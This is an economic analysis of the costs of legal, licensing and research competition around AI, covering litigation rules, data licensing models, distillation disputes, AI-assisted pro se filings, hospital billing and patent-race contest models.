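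Making the loser pay discourages weak claims, an advantage that a model of equal sides misses. Suppose a plaintiff would win only 10 percent of the time at equal effort. If each side pays its own costs, both spend 9 and the plaintiff expects to gain 1, so it sues. If the loser repays half of the winner's costs, the plaintiff would spend 6 and the defendant 11. The plaintiff's chance of winning would fall to 5.7 percent and it would expect to lose about 5, so it does not sue, and society saves the 18 that the two sides would have spent under the first rule. A plaintiff with a 90 percent chance at equal effort would expect to gain 88 instead of 81.

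Each evenly matched case that goes to judgment costs an extra 50, so the rule has to prevent almost three of these weak cases to offset one evenly matched case. The rule also discourages some strong claims. A novelist with an even chance against a frontier lab may not risk paying half of the lab's legal bill, even if a large publisher would.

The effect on settlements is less clear. If each side pays its own costs, and the sides are equal and agree about their chances, any settlement from 25 to 75 is better for both than a trial. If half the costs are repaid, the range widens to 0 to 100, because a trial would waste more.

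But people often go to court because each side is optimistic, and optimistic people expect the other side to end up paying. Suppose two sides are fighting over 100, and each thinks it has a 72 percent chance of winning and would spend 25 at trial. If each pays its own costs, the plaintiff will accept 47 and the defendant will offer up to 53, so they can settle. If the loser repays half of the winner's costs, the plaintiff wants at least 52.5 and the defendant will pay no more than 47.5, so they can't settle. If their trial costs also double to 50 each, as the contest model predicts, they can settle again, anywhere from 33 to 67.

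Making losers pay more of the legal costs would probably raise spending on AI lawsuits, because the law is unsettled and both sides can easily believe they will win. The case for doing so is much stronger where courts receive many clearly weak claims.

### The patent precedent

Patent suits are the best historical example of how large these costs can get. *The Direct Costs from NPE Disputes* (Bessen and Meurer, 2014) estimated that patent claims by non-practising entities, which own patents but don't make products with them, cost the companies they targeted $29 billion in 2011. Critics often call these entities patent trolls. The estimate combines a survey of 82 companies with a database of lawsuits, and it includes claims that never reached court.

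David Schwartz and Jay Kesan replied in *Analyzing the Role of Non-Practicing Entities in the Patent System* (2014) that most of the $29 billion consists of settlements and licence fees, which are transfers. They also objected that the surveyed companies were not a random sample and that the definition of a non-practising entity was broad enough to include universities and individual inventors.

The first objection is decisive if the aim is to measure waste. If a quarter of the $29 billion went to lawyers and staff time, the waste on the defendants' side was about $7 billion. In earlier work with Jennifer Ford, Bessen and Meurer argued that very little of what defendants lost reached small inventors. That weakens the claim that the payments rewarded invention, but a payment to an investor who bought a patent is still a transfer, not waste.

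Even $7 billion is more than ten times the rough estimate for AI lawsuits today. Thousands of small disputes can cost more than a few famous ones, because each needs its own lawyers and each company has to investigate the patents itself. If patent owners start bringing claims against the many businesses that use AI, rather than only the few that train large models, legal costs could rise far above the present estimate.

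### Enforcement or rent-seeking?

Some of this spending shouldn't be called rent-seeking. If a company's product injures someone and nobody can make the company pay, the victim bears the loss and the company's profit is higher as a result. A family that sues over a child's death is asking a court to enforce a duty. Their lawyers use up resources, but the prospect of such suits gives companies a reason to prevent the harm, much as spending on locks deters theft.

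The authors' piracy claim is also largely enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* quotes Deven Desai, a professor at Georgia Tech, as saying that books average about $20 and that Anthropic "should’ve just bought them". Many acts of piracy go unpunished, so a penalty has to exceed the price of a book to remove the gain from piracy. The settlement pays about 150 times that price per book, which would seem excessive if it only compensated for lost sales. A penalty of that size removes the gain only if a pirate expects to pay it for at least one in every 150 books pirated.

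The fight over whether training itself requires permission is harder to classify. The articles and songs already exist, so for those works a ruling only decides who gets the value they add to AI. But it could also affect how much people write and record in future, and it would guide companies outside the case.

A legitimate lawsuit against a competitor can also give the plaintiff an advantage by making the competitor's business more expensive, which economists call raising rivals' costs. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit and now owns a competing lab, xAI. If OpenAI broke promises to its donors, Musk's suit enforces them, but it would also help xAI if it tied up OpenAI's managers and worried its investors. Motives are hard to prove, and a claim can be true even if the motive for bringing it is bad.

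Estimators can avoid some of these judgements by including all legal costs in the narrow measure and also listing the costs of injury and piracy cases separately. The $97 million from the Anthropic case then stays in the total, but a reader who regards the case as enforcement can subtract it.

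## Counting the cost of licensing disputes

Some rights holders both license their work and sue over it. The New York Times, for example, licenses articles to Amazon while suing OpenAI and Microsoft. A licensing fee transfers money from the lab to the rights holder, so the cost to count is the resources both sides use to reach, avoid or enforce a deal.

### What labs buy

Most of the deals in the table come from a list in *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025). The Meta deal comes from *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026).

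| Material | Seller and buyer | Date | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | News Corp and OpenAI | May 2024 | Over $250 million for five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services |
| News | News Corp and Meta | By November 2026 | Up to $50 million a year |
| News | The New York Times and Amazon | 2025 | $20–25 million a year |
| Forum posts | Reddit and Google | February 2024 | About $60 million a year |
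| Books | HarperCollins and Microsoft | November 2024 | $5,000 per title, half of it for the author |
| Images | Shutterstock and four technology companies | 2021–2024 | $25–30 million per deal |
| Music | SourceAudio and two AI audio companies | July 2025 | $10 million over several years |

Health data can cost even more. Tempus sold access to anonymised patient and genetic records for $200 million over three years. Companies also license patents, often in secret, as when Google settled with Singular over chip designs. Labs sell access to their own models under terms that restrict customers from training competing models on the answers.

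Most deals are private, so any total for the market is incomplete. Rob Kelly, who tracks AI licensing, had logged 99 deals by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Seven news and forum deals have a reported annual price: the four in the table, a $16 million deal between OpenAI and the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith, and OpenAI's two deals with Indian newspaper groups, worth about $8 million together. They total roughly $205 million a year, which is 0.2 percent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue and less than the $300 million to $600 million that AI lawsuits probably cost.

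Publishers are still signing new deals, including one between Condé Nast and Meta (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*), but fewer deals now cover training. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, argues that nobody wants to pay for something a court might soon declare free. Buyers are shifting their spending to current content that chatbots use to answer questions.

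The deals also affect the lawsuits. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, points out that whether licensing is practical may influence whether courts allow training without permission. A publisher may therefore accept a low fee to show that a market for licences exists, and a lab may refuse a cheap licence to avoid providing evidence of one.

### What the disputes use up

Negotiating over data is unusually difficult. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas explain that a buyer can't judge data without examining them, but a buyer who examines them can copy them. Even after examining the data, the buyer may not know whether the seller had the right to sell them.

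Some useful deals fail because labs can't tell which archives are valuable. Suppose half of all archives are worth 100 to a lab and the other half are worth 20. The lab will pay at most 60, the average. If the owner of a good archive won't sell for less than 70, perhaps because chatbot answers will draw away readers, the deal fails and 30 of value is lost. That loss doesn't appear in any company's accounts, and it isn't rent-seeking spending, so an estimator should report it separately from the narrow measure.

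Where there is no licensing deal, website owners pay to block crawlers, the programs that copy web pages automatically, and the crawlers' operators pay to get around the blocks. Tobitt reports that a judge found it plausible that the AI search company Perplexity conspired to bypass access controls and obtain Reddit's posts through other companies' scrapers. Pachal cites figures from DataDome showing that scraping rose 185 percent in a year. DataDome sells protection against scraping, so it benefits from alarm about it, and some of the scraping has nothing to do with AI.

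Labs also duplicate one another's work. If five labs each spend 10 collecting and cleaning the same public pages, sharing one copy would save 40 in total. But they would probably duplicate this work even if every owner of the pages gave permission, because no lab wants to help its rivals. Duplicate collection should therefore count as race spending, except where a dispute over access causes it.

Any rough estimate of the total relies on assumptions. Pachal cites an estimate of about $1 billion for the business of scraping and reselling web content. If resellers spend 5 to 20 percent of that on getting past blocks, and website owners spend the same amount on keeping them out, the two sides together spend $100 million to $400 million a year. If companies also hold 100 serious licensing negotiations a year, each taking $200,000 to $1 million of lawyers' and managers' time, that adds $20 million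 to $100 million. Monitoring how AI companies use licensed material would add more.

### When a buyer needs every owner

Divided ownership can leave both buyers and sellers worse off, even if negotiating costs nothing. Suppose a developer needs permission from every one of several data owners. Economists call such inputs complements. Suppose also that supplying the data costs nothing. Developers value the full set differently, and at a total price of P, a share 1 − P of them buy it.

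A single owner earns P(1 − P), which is highest when P is 1/2. Half of the developers buy, and the owner earns 1/4.

Now suppose two owners charge p and q. The first earns p(1 − p − q), which is highest when p = (1 − q)/2. The second faces the same problem, so each charges 1/3. The total price is 2/3, only a third of the developers buy, and the owners together earn 2/9, less than the single owner did. Each owner charges too much because it ignores how its price reduces the other's sales. With n owners, each charges 1/(n + 1), for a total of n/(n + 1).

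| Owners | Total price | Developers who buy | Owners' combined income | Developers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% | 0.22 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 17% | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 9% | 0.08 | 0.004 |

Several monopolies over parts of the same product are even worse for buyers than a single monopoly. When the parts have two owners instead of one, the market produces about a quarter less value.

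### When one archive can replace another

Most training data don't fit this model, because a lab that can't agree with one newspaper can usually train on others. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes the value of a single work in a huge training set as often close to zero. Pachal gives the example of an enchilada recipe, saying that even if yours is the best in the world, the AI needs only one.

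Owners of substitutes, which are inputs that can replace one another, have the opposite problem. If two archives are equally good and cost nothing to supply, each owner will undercut the other until the price reaches zero. Free collections such as Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, also hold prices down. *Dream machine* (2026) lists image and video generators from Adobe, Getty Images and Moonvalley trained on licensed or public-domain material, so no single outside archive was essential. Adobe's example is less clear-cut because critics objected that its training set included AI-generated images.

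Some data are complements. A song usually has one copyright in the composition and another in the recording, and a music generator trained on the recording may need licences to both. A single chip may use hundreds of patented designs. A research assistant meant to cover all of science needs work from every large publisher. *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models* argues that relying on licences would leave developers in a weak position against these publishers.

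Data that were substitutes before training can also become complements afterwards. A lab could have left out one newspaper with little loss, but it can't easily remove that newspaper's articles from a finished model, so each owner can threaten the whole model. The New York Times, for instance, asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that include its work. A lab that buys licences before training has a much stronger bargaining position.

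Where works are substitutes, fees may be too low to support new work. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models one AI company buying from many creators. Suppose each unit of quality from a highly original writer is worth 100 to the company. The first unit costs the writer almost nothing to produce, and each further unit costs 10 more than the last. Producing about ten units would be best for society. But to get more units, the company has to raise the price it pays for all of them, so it buys only five, at 50 each.

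In a large market of similar creators, those who follow common trends still supply about 79 percent of the ideal effort, compared with 50 percent for the most original. Trend-followers' work overlaps, so each cut in effort makes the remaining effort more valuable, and the company cuts less. Dai and colleagues call the difference an "originality penalty". Their model gives a single buyer all the bargaining power, so it probably exaggerates the problem for an owner like News Corp, which has sold to both OpenAI and Meta.

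### Collective and compulsory licences

Under a collective licence, one organisation licenses many owners' work for a single fee and divides the money among them. Music licensing has worked this way for decades. The organisation prices the works as a single owner would. If the works are complements and there are ten owners, this lowers the total price from 0.91 to 0.50 and triples the owners' earnings.

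If the works are substitutes, the same organisation acts as a cartel. It raises the price from zero to 0.50, and half the developers stop buying. Some of the owners' extra income may pay for new work, but the licence doesn't make bargaining more efficient, as it does for complements.

Dai and colleagues propose a way to avoid the high price. The organisation would charge a fixed sum plus an amount that depends on creators' effort, and pay each creator according to how much their work contributed. In the model, this restores the ideal level of effort. However, this result depends on everyone having full information and on the organisation acting in creators' interests, and Dai and colleagues warn against treating the proposal as a finished policy.

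The Internet Licensing Collective, which pays publishers for content used in AI search, began selling licences in November 2026. Yahoo was its first customer (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). The payments depend on how an AI product uses the content and whether it credits the publisher, which is easier to measure than how much an article contributed to training.

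Labs and their allies object mainly to the scale of licensing. Matthew Sag, a law professor, argues that collective payment can't work for the whole internet. If a $1 billion fund covered 10 billion web pages, each page would earn 10 cents, and finding the owner would usually cost more than that. In *The Battle for Data*, a study Meta paid for, Biga (2026) prefers the European approach, in which developers may use works unless the owner opts out. Rights holders reply that licensing already works, and Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025) lists existing licences as evidence. Both sides may be right, because licensing works from a few hundred large owners is much easier than licensing them from millions of small ones.

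Creators worry about who gets the licensing money. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) points out that many authors have transferred their rights to publishers, labels or studios, which may owe them nothing extra. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined 24 major deals and found that only seven paid the original creators. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) argues that better training data may also produce models that replace more of the people who supplied the data.

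A compulsory licence goes further by letting developers use the work without asking, in return for a fee that a regulator or court sets. No owner can hold out, so it solves the problem of complements completely. But creators lose the right to refuse, which some value more than the fee. The licence also starts a new contest over how high the fee should be. If a decision would move $200 million between labs and owners, two equal sides in a lottery contest at r = 1 would spend a combined $100 million trying to influence it. Actual political spending is usually far below such predictions.

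Extended collective licences are a compromise that covers owners who never joined the licensing organisation but lets them opt out (discussed in Axhamn 2025, *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning*). In March 2026 the European Parliament urged the European Commission to support voluntary collective licences, and Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* suggests that compulsory ones could follow. The case for compulsory licences seems strongest for music and other complements, and weak for ordinary web pages.

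### Fighting over a model's answers

Labs face a similar problem when other developers distill their models, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026).

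In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In a joint cybersecurity advisory, the agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The companies allegedly shared bulk subscriptions among developers and used intermediaries to get around the American labs' regional restrictions.

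Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and the agencies accept it as a legitimate technique. They object to its scale and to violations of terms of use. AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice at a meeting in July and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no specific commitments.

Sources disagree about how much it helped. The agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, and an American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, but R1 came out months before GPT-5. They may mean later versions of V3.

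If a copied model lets customers pay less for the same service, the lab's lost profit is a transfer to those customers. The waste is the money spent on intermediaries, disguised accounts and the labs' defences. The agencies recommend that labs monitor accounts for suspicious use, share information, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers.

Altering answers can also hurt honest customers. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a copier, and a detector catches 90 percent of copiers but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Among a million accounts, it flags 900 copiers and 9,990 honest customers, so honest customers make up 92 percent of those who get worse answers.

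The labs' spending on defence isn't public. If five labs each assign 20 to 50 people to it, at $500,000 to $1 million per person, defence would cost $50 million to $250 million a year. Adding the costs of blocking, evasion and negotiation would put the total for licensing disputes at $170 million to $750 million a year. Better evidence could easily move the estimate outside that range.

### Do the rents pay for new work?

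Boldrin and Levine argue that rents from intellectual property invite wasteful competition. They distinguish private rent-seeking, such as spending on secrecy, from public rent-seeking, which means getting a monopoly from the government. A lab engages in private rent-seeking when it hides its model's reasoning from customers to prevent distillation, and in public rent-seeking when it lobbies for a ban on distillation.

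Boldrin and Levine dispute the usual defence of patents, that inventors give up secrecy by publishing their methods in return for protection. They argue that if a patent lasts 20 years, an inventor will patent only what would have leaked sooner. So secrets that would have lasted longer stay secret, and the inventor has a monopoly on the rest for longer than secrecy would have provided.

Legal protection can even increase spending on secrecy. In one model, an innovator can pay to keep its method secret and can also buy the option of a legal monopoly in case the secret gets out. An innovator with that option expands production further, which makes remaining the only producer more valuable, so it may spend more on secrecy than it would without the option. This happens when legal protection is expensive, and a government that wants to collect as much as possible from innovators will make it expensive.

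The main defense of these rents is that they pay for creative work. In the model by Dai and colleagues, creators who receive nothing produce nothing, which is too extreme. People wrote books and newspapers before AI companies paid for them, and Boldrin and Levine argue that some innovation would happen without legal protection. But chatbots now replace some visits to sources, which reduces the income that paid for the work. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a model by Yang and Zhang in which letting labs train freely helps society when data are plentiful but backfires when new human work is scarce.

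The age of the work therefore matters a great deal. Boldrin and Levine criticise a law that extended American copyrights by 20 years even for existing works, which had already been created without that incentive. A fee for an old archive likewise encourages no new work unless writers expect similar fees in future. The reply is much more convincing for today's news, which someone has to keep reporting, but only if publishers spend the money on journalism. Le Monde gives its journalists 25 percent of its AI licensing revenue, but few other publishers are known to have made a similar commitment.

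## What happens when both sides of a dispute use AI

AI also makes it cheaper to compete for prizes that have nothing to do with AI. A worker can use a chatbot to draft a lawsuit, and the employer's lawyers can use one to answer it. The narrow measure leaves these costs out because the prizes aren't rents from AI. But the costs still affect the size of the AI surplus, since people may spend what AI saves them on fighting harder.

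### Why cheaper effort may save nothing

Suppose a plaintiff and a defendant compete for a prize V in a lottery contest at r = 1, and each page of legal argument costs c. A party that writes x pages against the other's y expects to gain

V · x/(x + y) − cx

Each side keeps writing until another page adds only as much to its expected winnings as it costs. For a side that writes x pages against an opponent's y, this happens when Vy/(x + y)² = c, where V is the prize and c is the cost per page. If both sides face the same cost, each writes V/(4c) pages and spends V/4. When AI halves c, each writes twice as many pages, but total spending stays at half the prize and each side still wins half the time.

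Litigants can't save money when AI lowers the cost of legal writing, because each side's chances of winning depend on how much it writes relative to the other. A furniture maker whose costs halve, by contrast, can make the same number of chairs for half the money.

If the two sides' costs are c₁ and c₂, each spends Vc₁c₂/(c₁ + c₂)², and the side with cost c₁ wins with probability c₂/(c₁ + c₂). The table shows what happens when AI halves the cost for any side that uses it.

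| Who uses AI | Total spending | Plaintiff's chance | Plaintiff's expected gain | Defendant's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50V | 1/2 | 0.25V | 0.25V |
| Plaintiff only | 0.44V | 2/3 | 0.44V | 0.11V |
| Both | 0.50V | 1/2 | 0.25V | 0.25V |

Total spending falls when only the plaintiff uses AI, because the contest is less even. But the defendant can then gain 0.14V by adopting AI too, which leaves both sides only as well off as they were before either had it. Each would pay up to 0.14V to keep AI while the other has it. If a supplier charges each of them 0.10V, both end up worse off than if neither had AI.

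This could also inflate survey estimates of what AI is worth. In the survey that valued AI at $172 billion a year, each person considered giving it up while everyone else kept it. The two litigants would ask for a total of 0.28V to give up AI on those terms, but they would lose nothing if both gave it up at once.

### When the result fails

The result depends on both sides being free to do more. If a court limits each side to the number of pages it wrote before AI, total spending falls from 0.50V to 0.25V and the odds stay even.

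It also assumes that the dispute would have happened anyway. A worker with a $10,000 claim who expects to gain $2,500 from the contest won't sue if preparing the complaint takes $4,000 worth of time. If AI cuts the preparation to $1,000, the worker sues, and the total cost rises from nothing to $6,000. Most of that is wasted if the claim is baseless, but if the employer did withhold wages, it is the cost of enforcing the law.

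The formula leaves out the time that judges and officials spend on a dispute. If the parties file twice as many pages and a judge reads no faster than before, the public pays for twice as much reading time, even though the parties spend the same.

AI could reduce spending if it produced better evidence and made rulings more accurate. In the earlier example of a contest with a favourite and a prize of 100, total spending fell from 50 to 18 when the favourite's chance of winning at equal effort rose from 50 to 90 percent.

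Whether AI improves the odds for people with little money depends on whether it helps them more than their opponents. The small publisher in the earlier example could afford only 4 against a lab's 16, and won a fifth of the time. If AI halves both sides' costs, neither their spending nor the odds change. If it halves only the publisher's costs, the publisher wins 28 percent of the time, even though the lab raises its spending to 20. AI may well help people without lawyers more, because professionals could already produce adequate documents.

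### Lawsuits without lawyers

The best data come from American federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examines about 4.6 million civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. Cases in which at least one side had no lawyer rose from an average of 23,210 a year between 2005 and 2022, around 11 percent of the total, to 41,490 in fiscal year 2025, or 16.8 percent. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives a further 29,323 for 2026 by May.

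Nearly all of the growth came from plaintiffs. It was concentrated in areas where writing the complaint is a large part of the work, such as civil rights and foreclosure. In complex areas such as patents, the share barely changed. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides stayed roughly constant, so there is little sign that people are replacing their lawyers with chatbots.

By the second quarter of 2025, the number of filings, orders and other entries in the cases' first 180 days had also risen, to 158 percent above the average before AI. The number of cases had risen by only about 80 percent, so entries per case probably rose by around 40 percent. Cases took as long to finish as before. This fits the prediction that people put more effort into disputes when effort gets cheaper, but Shah and Levy didn't measure what either side spent.

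Opponents pay part of the cost. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, reports that employment suits by people without lawyers rose 49 percent in a year (Strom, 2026, *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*).

It is less clear whether the plaintiffs do any better. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) checked 12,842 complaints for signs of AI writing, such as sentences of similar length and words that chatbots favour. Among recent complaints not written on standard court forms, 13.9 percent showed these signs, after subtracting the share that did so before ChatGPT existed. Among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the complaints that looked AI-written and 53.6 percent of the others. The plaintiffs' win rates were 6.4 and 8.4 percent respectively, but the first figure represents three wins in 47 judgments, too few to show a difference.

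Chatbots may add citations without adding the facts a claim needs, or encourage people to file weak claims. Even so, if more people sue and the win rate stays the same, more people win. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, one plaintiff with no legal training called AI "a game changer" for people who speak English as a second language.

The growth in filings by self-represented plaintiffs doesn't seem to come mainly from the poorest of them. Cohen-Sasson found that the share with fee waivers fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent. Total filings by self-represented plaintiffs rose 55 percent, so the number with waivers still grew by roughly 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent for those without.

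Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that AI may not have caused the rise in filings. The rise began in 2021, household debt was growing, and in 2025 federal agencies cut back the enforcement that might have made private suits unnecessary. The debt explanation is weak, because people who fall behind on debts usually become defendants, and the number of defendants without lawyers fell. Weaker enforcement could explain part of the jump in 2025 but not the rise in 2024.

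Georgetown Law also doubts the software Shah and Levy used to detect AI writing, partly because its benchmark didn't include legal documents. But the software flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the 18 percent it flagged in early 2026. It may still miss AI text that someone has rewritten.

AI probably caused much of the increase, but too few complaints show visible signs of AI writing to account for all of it. Additional filings make up about 35 percent of the recent total, more than twice the share of complaints that Cohen-Sasson's method identified as AI-written. Either many people use AI in ways that don't show in the complaint, such as asking whether they have a case, or other causes also contributed.

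### Hospitals and insurers

American insurers usually pay a hospital more for an admission if the patient's record lists complications. Hospitals now use AI scribes, which turn conversations with patients into notes, and software that searches records for diagnoses they can bill for. Insurers use AI to review the hospitals' bills and sometimes reduce them.

Insurers and providers also argue over prior authorisation, the approval that insurers require before some treatments. *Administrative AI* (2026), the Peterson Health Technology Institute's report on a workshop of industry leaders and officials, puts the cost of each round of a request at $40–50 for the insurer and $20–30 for the provider. If AI halves the cost of a round but doubles the number of rounds, the total cost stays the same. Several participants described such "bot wars", though the report doesn't count the exchanges. It found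 no evidence yet that AI had lowered the average cost per claim once the price of the software was included.

Each side nevertheless expects to save money. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* cites forecast savings of nearly $1 billion in 2026 for the insurer UnitedHealth and about $400 million for the hospital chain HCA. Their sum overstates the combined benefit to the extent that each company assumes the other side won't respond.

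The most careful evidence on AI scribes comes from the University of California, San Francisco. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared changes in billing among 698 doctors who adopted scribes with changes among 867 who didn't. Adopters billed for more work, worth about $3,044 a year per doctor, and insurers didn't reject more of their claims. They also had 0.8 more patient visits a week, so at least part of the extra revenue paid for extra care. Doctors chose whether to use the scribes, and those who did may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

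Suppliers' figures are much higher. The Peterson report cites a report on one supplier's product, in which an AI scribe raised a health system's revenue by $1,004 a month per provider, almost four times the San Francisco estimate. *Policy brief*, an article on the "coding arms race", describes how suppliers have moved from advertising relief for tired doctors to advertising higher revenue.

Insurers argue that hospitals are billing for patients as if they were sicker, without treating them differently. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) analysed claims from Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers between April 2022 and March 2025. At hospitals where diagnoses of anaemia after childbirth grew by more than 30 percent, the share of maternity patients with the diagnosis rose from 4.0 to 12.3 percent. Blood transfusions, a common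 treatment, rose only from 0.8 to 1.2 percent. At other hospitals, the share with the diagnosis rose from 7.9 to 8.2 percent.

The fast-growing hospitals started well below the others, so some of the increase may have corrected earlier omissions. But they ended well above the others, and when an insurer audited maternity cases at one hospital, an extreme example, fewer than 20 percent met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis. The study's evidence on AI's role is much weaker, because it doesn't observe which hospitals used AI and relies on billing having changed while the tools were spreading.

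The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the trend to older and sicker patients, new coding rules, and simpler cases moving out of hospitals. These factors could explain a gradual national increase, but they don't easily explain why one diagnosis tripled at some hospitals and hardly changed at others. The association also complains that insurers force hospitals to appeal by cutting payments automatically, without reading the records.

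The total cost is uncertain. HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) cites an estimate by the insurers' data company that AI-enabled coding added $2.3 billion to spending over three years. *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) cites a later insurer study that put the added cost of AI-assisted coding at $942 million through 2025. Any extra payment for unchanged care is a transfer to hospitals from insurers, and eventually from people who pay premiums. The waste is the software, staff time and appeals that both sides use to fight over that money.

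When insurers respond to inflated bills with across-the-board cuts, providers without AI receive less even though they didn't gain from the earlier increase. These providers tend to be smaller and more rural.

Some of the extra effort could correct mistakes. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance programme for older Americans, providers and patients appeal only 12 percent of refused authorisations but win 82 percent of those appeals. The cases they appeal are probably stronger than average, but easier appeals would surely reverse some other wrong refusals. Sharing the rules in advance looks more promising. Optum, a company owned by UnitedHealth, reported that a trial of this with the Cleveland Clinic reduced appeals by 88 percent, though nobody knows whether it would work as well elsewhere.

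*Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that billing companies blame the billing system rather than AI. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but they have a point, because a hospital has much less reason to search for extra diagnoses if they don't raise its payment.

### Public comments and patents

American agencies must consider the arguments in public comments on a proposed rule, but they don't count comments as votes. A thousand AI-written versions of one argument should therefore achieve little more than a single good one, although officials still have to sort through them. In 2019, before ChatGPT, the Harvard student Max Weiss submitted 1,001 computer-generated comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of all comments, and volunteers could not reliably tell them from human writing. The experiment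 showed that flooding an agency was feasible, but it did not show whether flooding changes decisions or how common it has become.

Cheaper drafting could also lead companies to file more patent applications around the same product, and competitors to file more in response. Each company might end up no better protected, while examiners would have more to read. But a rise in applications wouldn't prove this, because AI can also help people invent. More applications per invention, or a rising rejection rate, would be better evidence of rent-seeking.

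### A model of AI and manipulation

*AI-Enabled Rent-Seeking* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) models people who use generative AI to profit from misleading others, for example with fake social media content. These people don't compete for a shared prize, so the model can't be used to test whether rivals' efforts cancel out. Transparency, S, ranges from 0 to 1. In each period, AI raises transparency by γ because it makes information easier to find and check, while rent-seeking lowers it by δ times the average rent-seeking effort, R. Rent-seeking is more profitable when transparency is low.

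Transparency stays constant only if γ = δR, so Zhang and Zhang conclude that long-run rent-seeking equals γ/δ. Taken literally, this means the more AI improves transparency, the more rent-seeking there is in the long run. The formula doesn't include a tax on rent-seeking, although they also argue that a tax would reduce the long-run level.

The model includes an extra gain from AI manipulation but doesn't specify its form. Without that gain, the steady state is unstable. A slight rise in transparency makes rent-seeking less profitable, so people do less of it, and transparency keeps rising to its maximum.

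The simulations end up near that maximum. Rent-seeking falls from about 1 to almost 0 within 20 rounds, which conflicts with the formula unless γ is tiny compared with δ. The simulations also add fines and damage to reputation, but Zhang and Zhang had no data to set the size of either. Their robustness test changes only the weights society gives two kinds of harm. The simulated rent-seekers' behaviour doesn't depend on those weights, so the test could not have changed it. The simulations show that strong enough penalties deter manipulation in this model, but not whether AI has increased or reduced rent-seeking.

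## Deciding how much of the race to count, and adding up

Fights over laws, lawsuits and licences probably use up about $1 billion a year. The research race among frontier labs costs more than a hundred times as much, so the total depends mainly on how much of that research spending only changes which lab wins.

### The same game with different waste

Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, showed that these three kinds of competition can be the same game. Suppose each lab in a patent race makes a single investment at the start. One lab invests x, all of them together invest X, and each dollar adds a to the yearly rate of discovery. The lab's chance of being first is then x/X. If the winner receives V on the day of the discovery and the discount rate is d, the lab's expected gain is

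V · ax/(aX + d) − x

When d is close to zero, this becomes V · x/X − x, which is Tullock's lottery contest at r = 1. *Optimal Sequential Contests* uses this derivation to apply results about lobbying to research.

An innovation tournament, in which the best result wins, can lead to the same formula. For example, a lab that runs 30 of 100 equally promising experiments has a 30 percent chance of getting the best result. *Equivalent Contests* describes the equivalence as holding only under certain conditions, for particular models of tournaments and patent races.

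Rivals playing the same game spend the same amounts, but how much of that is wasted can differ. Suppose two lobbying firms each spend 25 competing for a prize of 100. All 50 is wasted because nobody outside the contest benefits. Two labs in a patent race would also spend 25 each, but their spending brings the discovery forward. Say the average wait is two years with both labs and four years with only one. If users would gain 40 a year from the discovery, the second lab's 25 brings them 80. If they would gain only 5 a year, it brings them 10, and 15 is wasted. The labs spend 50 in both cases because neither receives the users' gains.

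Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2017), in *Productive and Unproductive Competition*, work out when firms spend too much on such a race. In their model, two firms compete and both can fail. Suppose the prize is 100 and a firm's chance of winning is its own spending divided by the sum of 12 and both firms' spending. Each firm spends 24, and one of them succeeds 80 percent of the time. They spend too much if the discovery is worth less than three times as much to society as to the winner. If the problem is harder, so that the 12 becomes 28, each firm spends 21 and one of them succeeds 60 percent of the time. The threshold then falls from three to 1.75, because a second attempt is more useful when the first is more likely to fail.

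### Business stealing and spillovers

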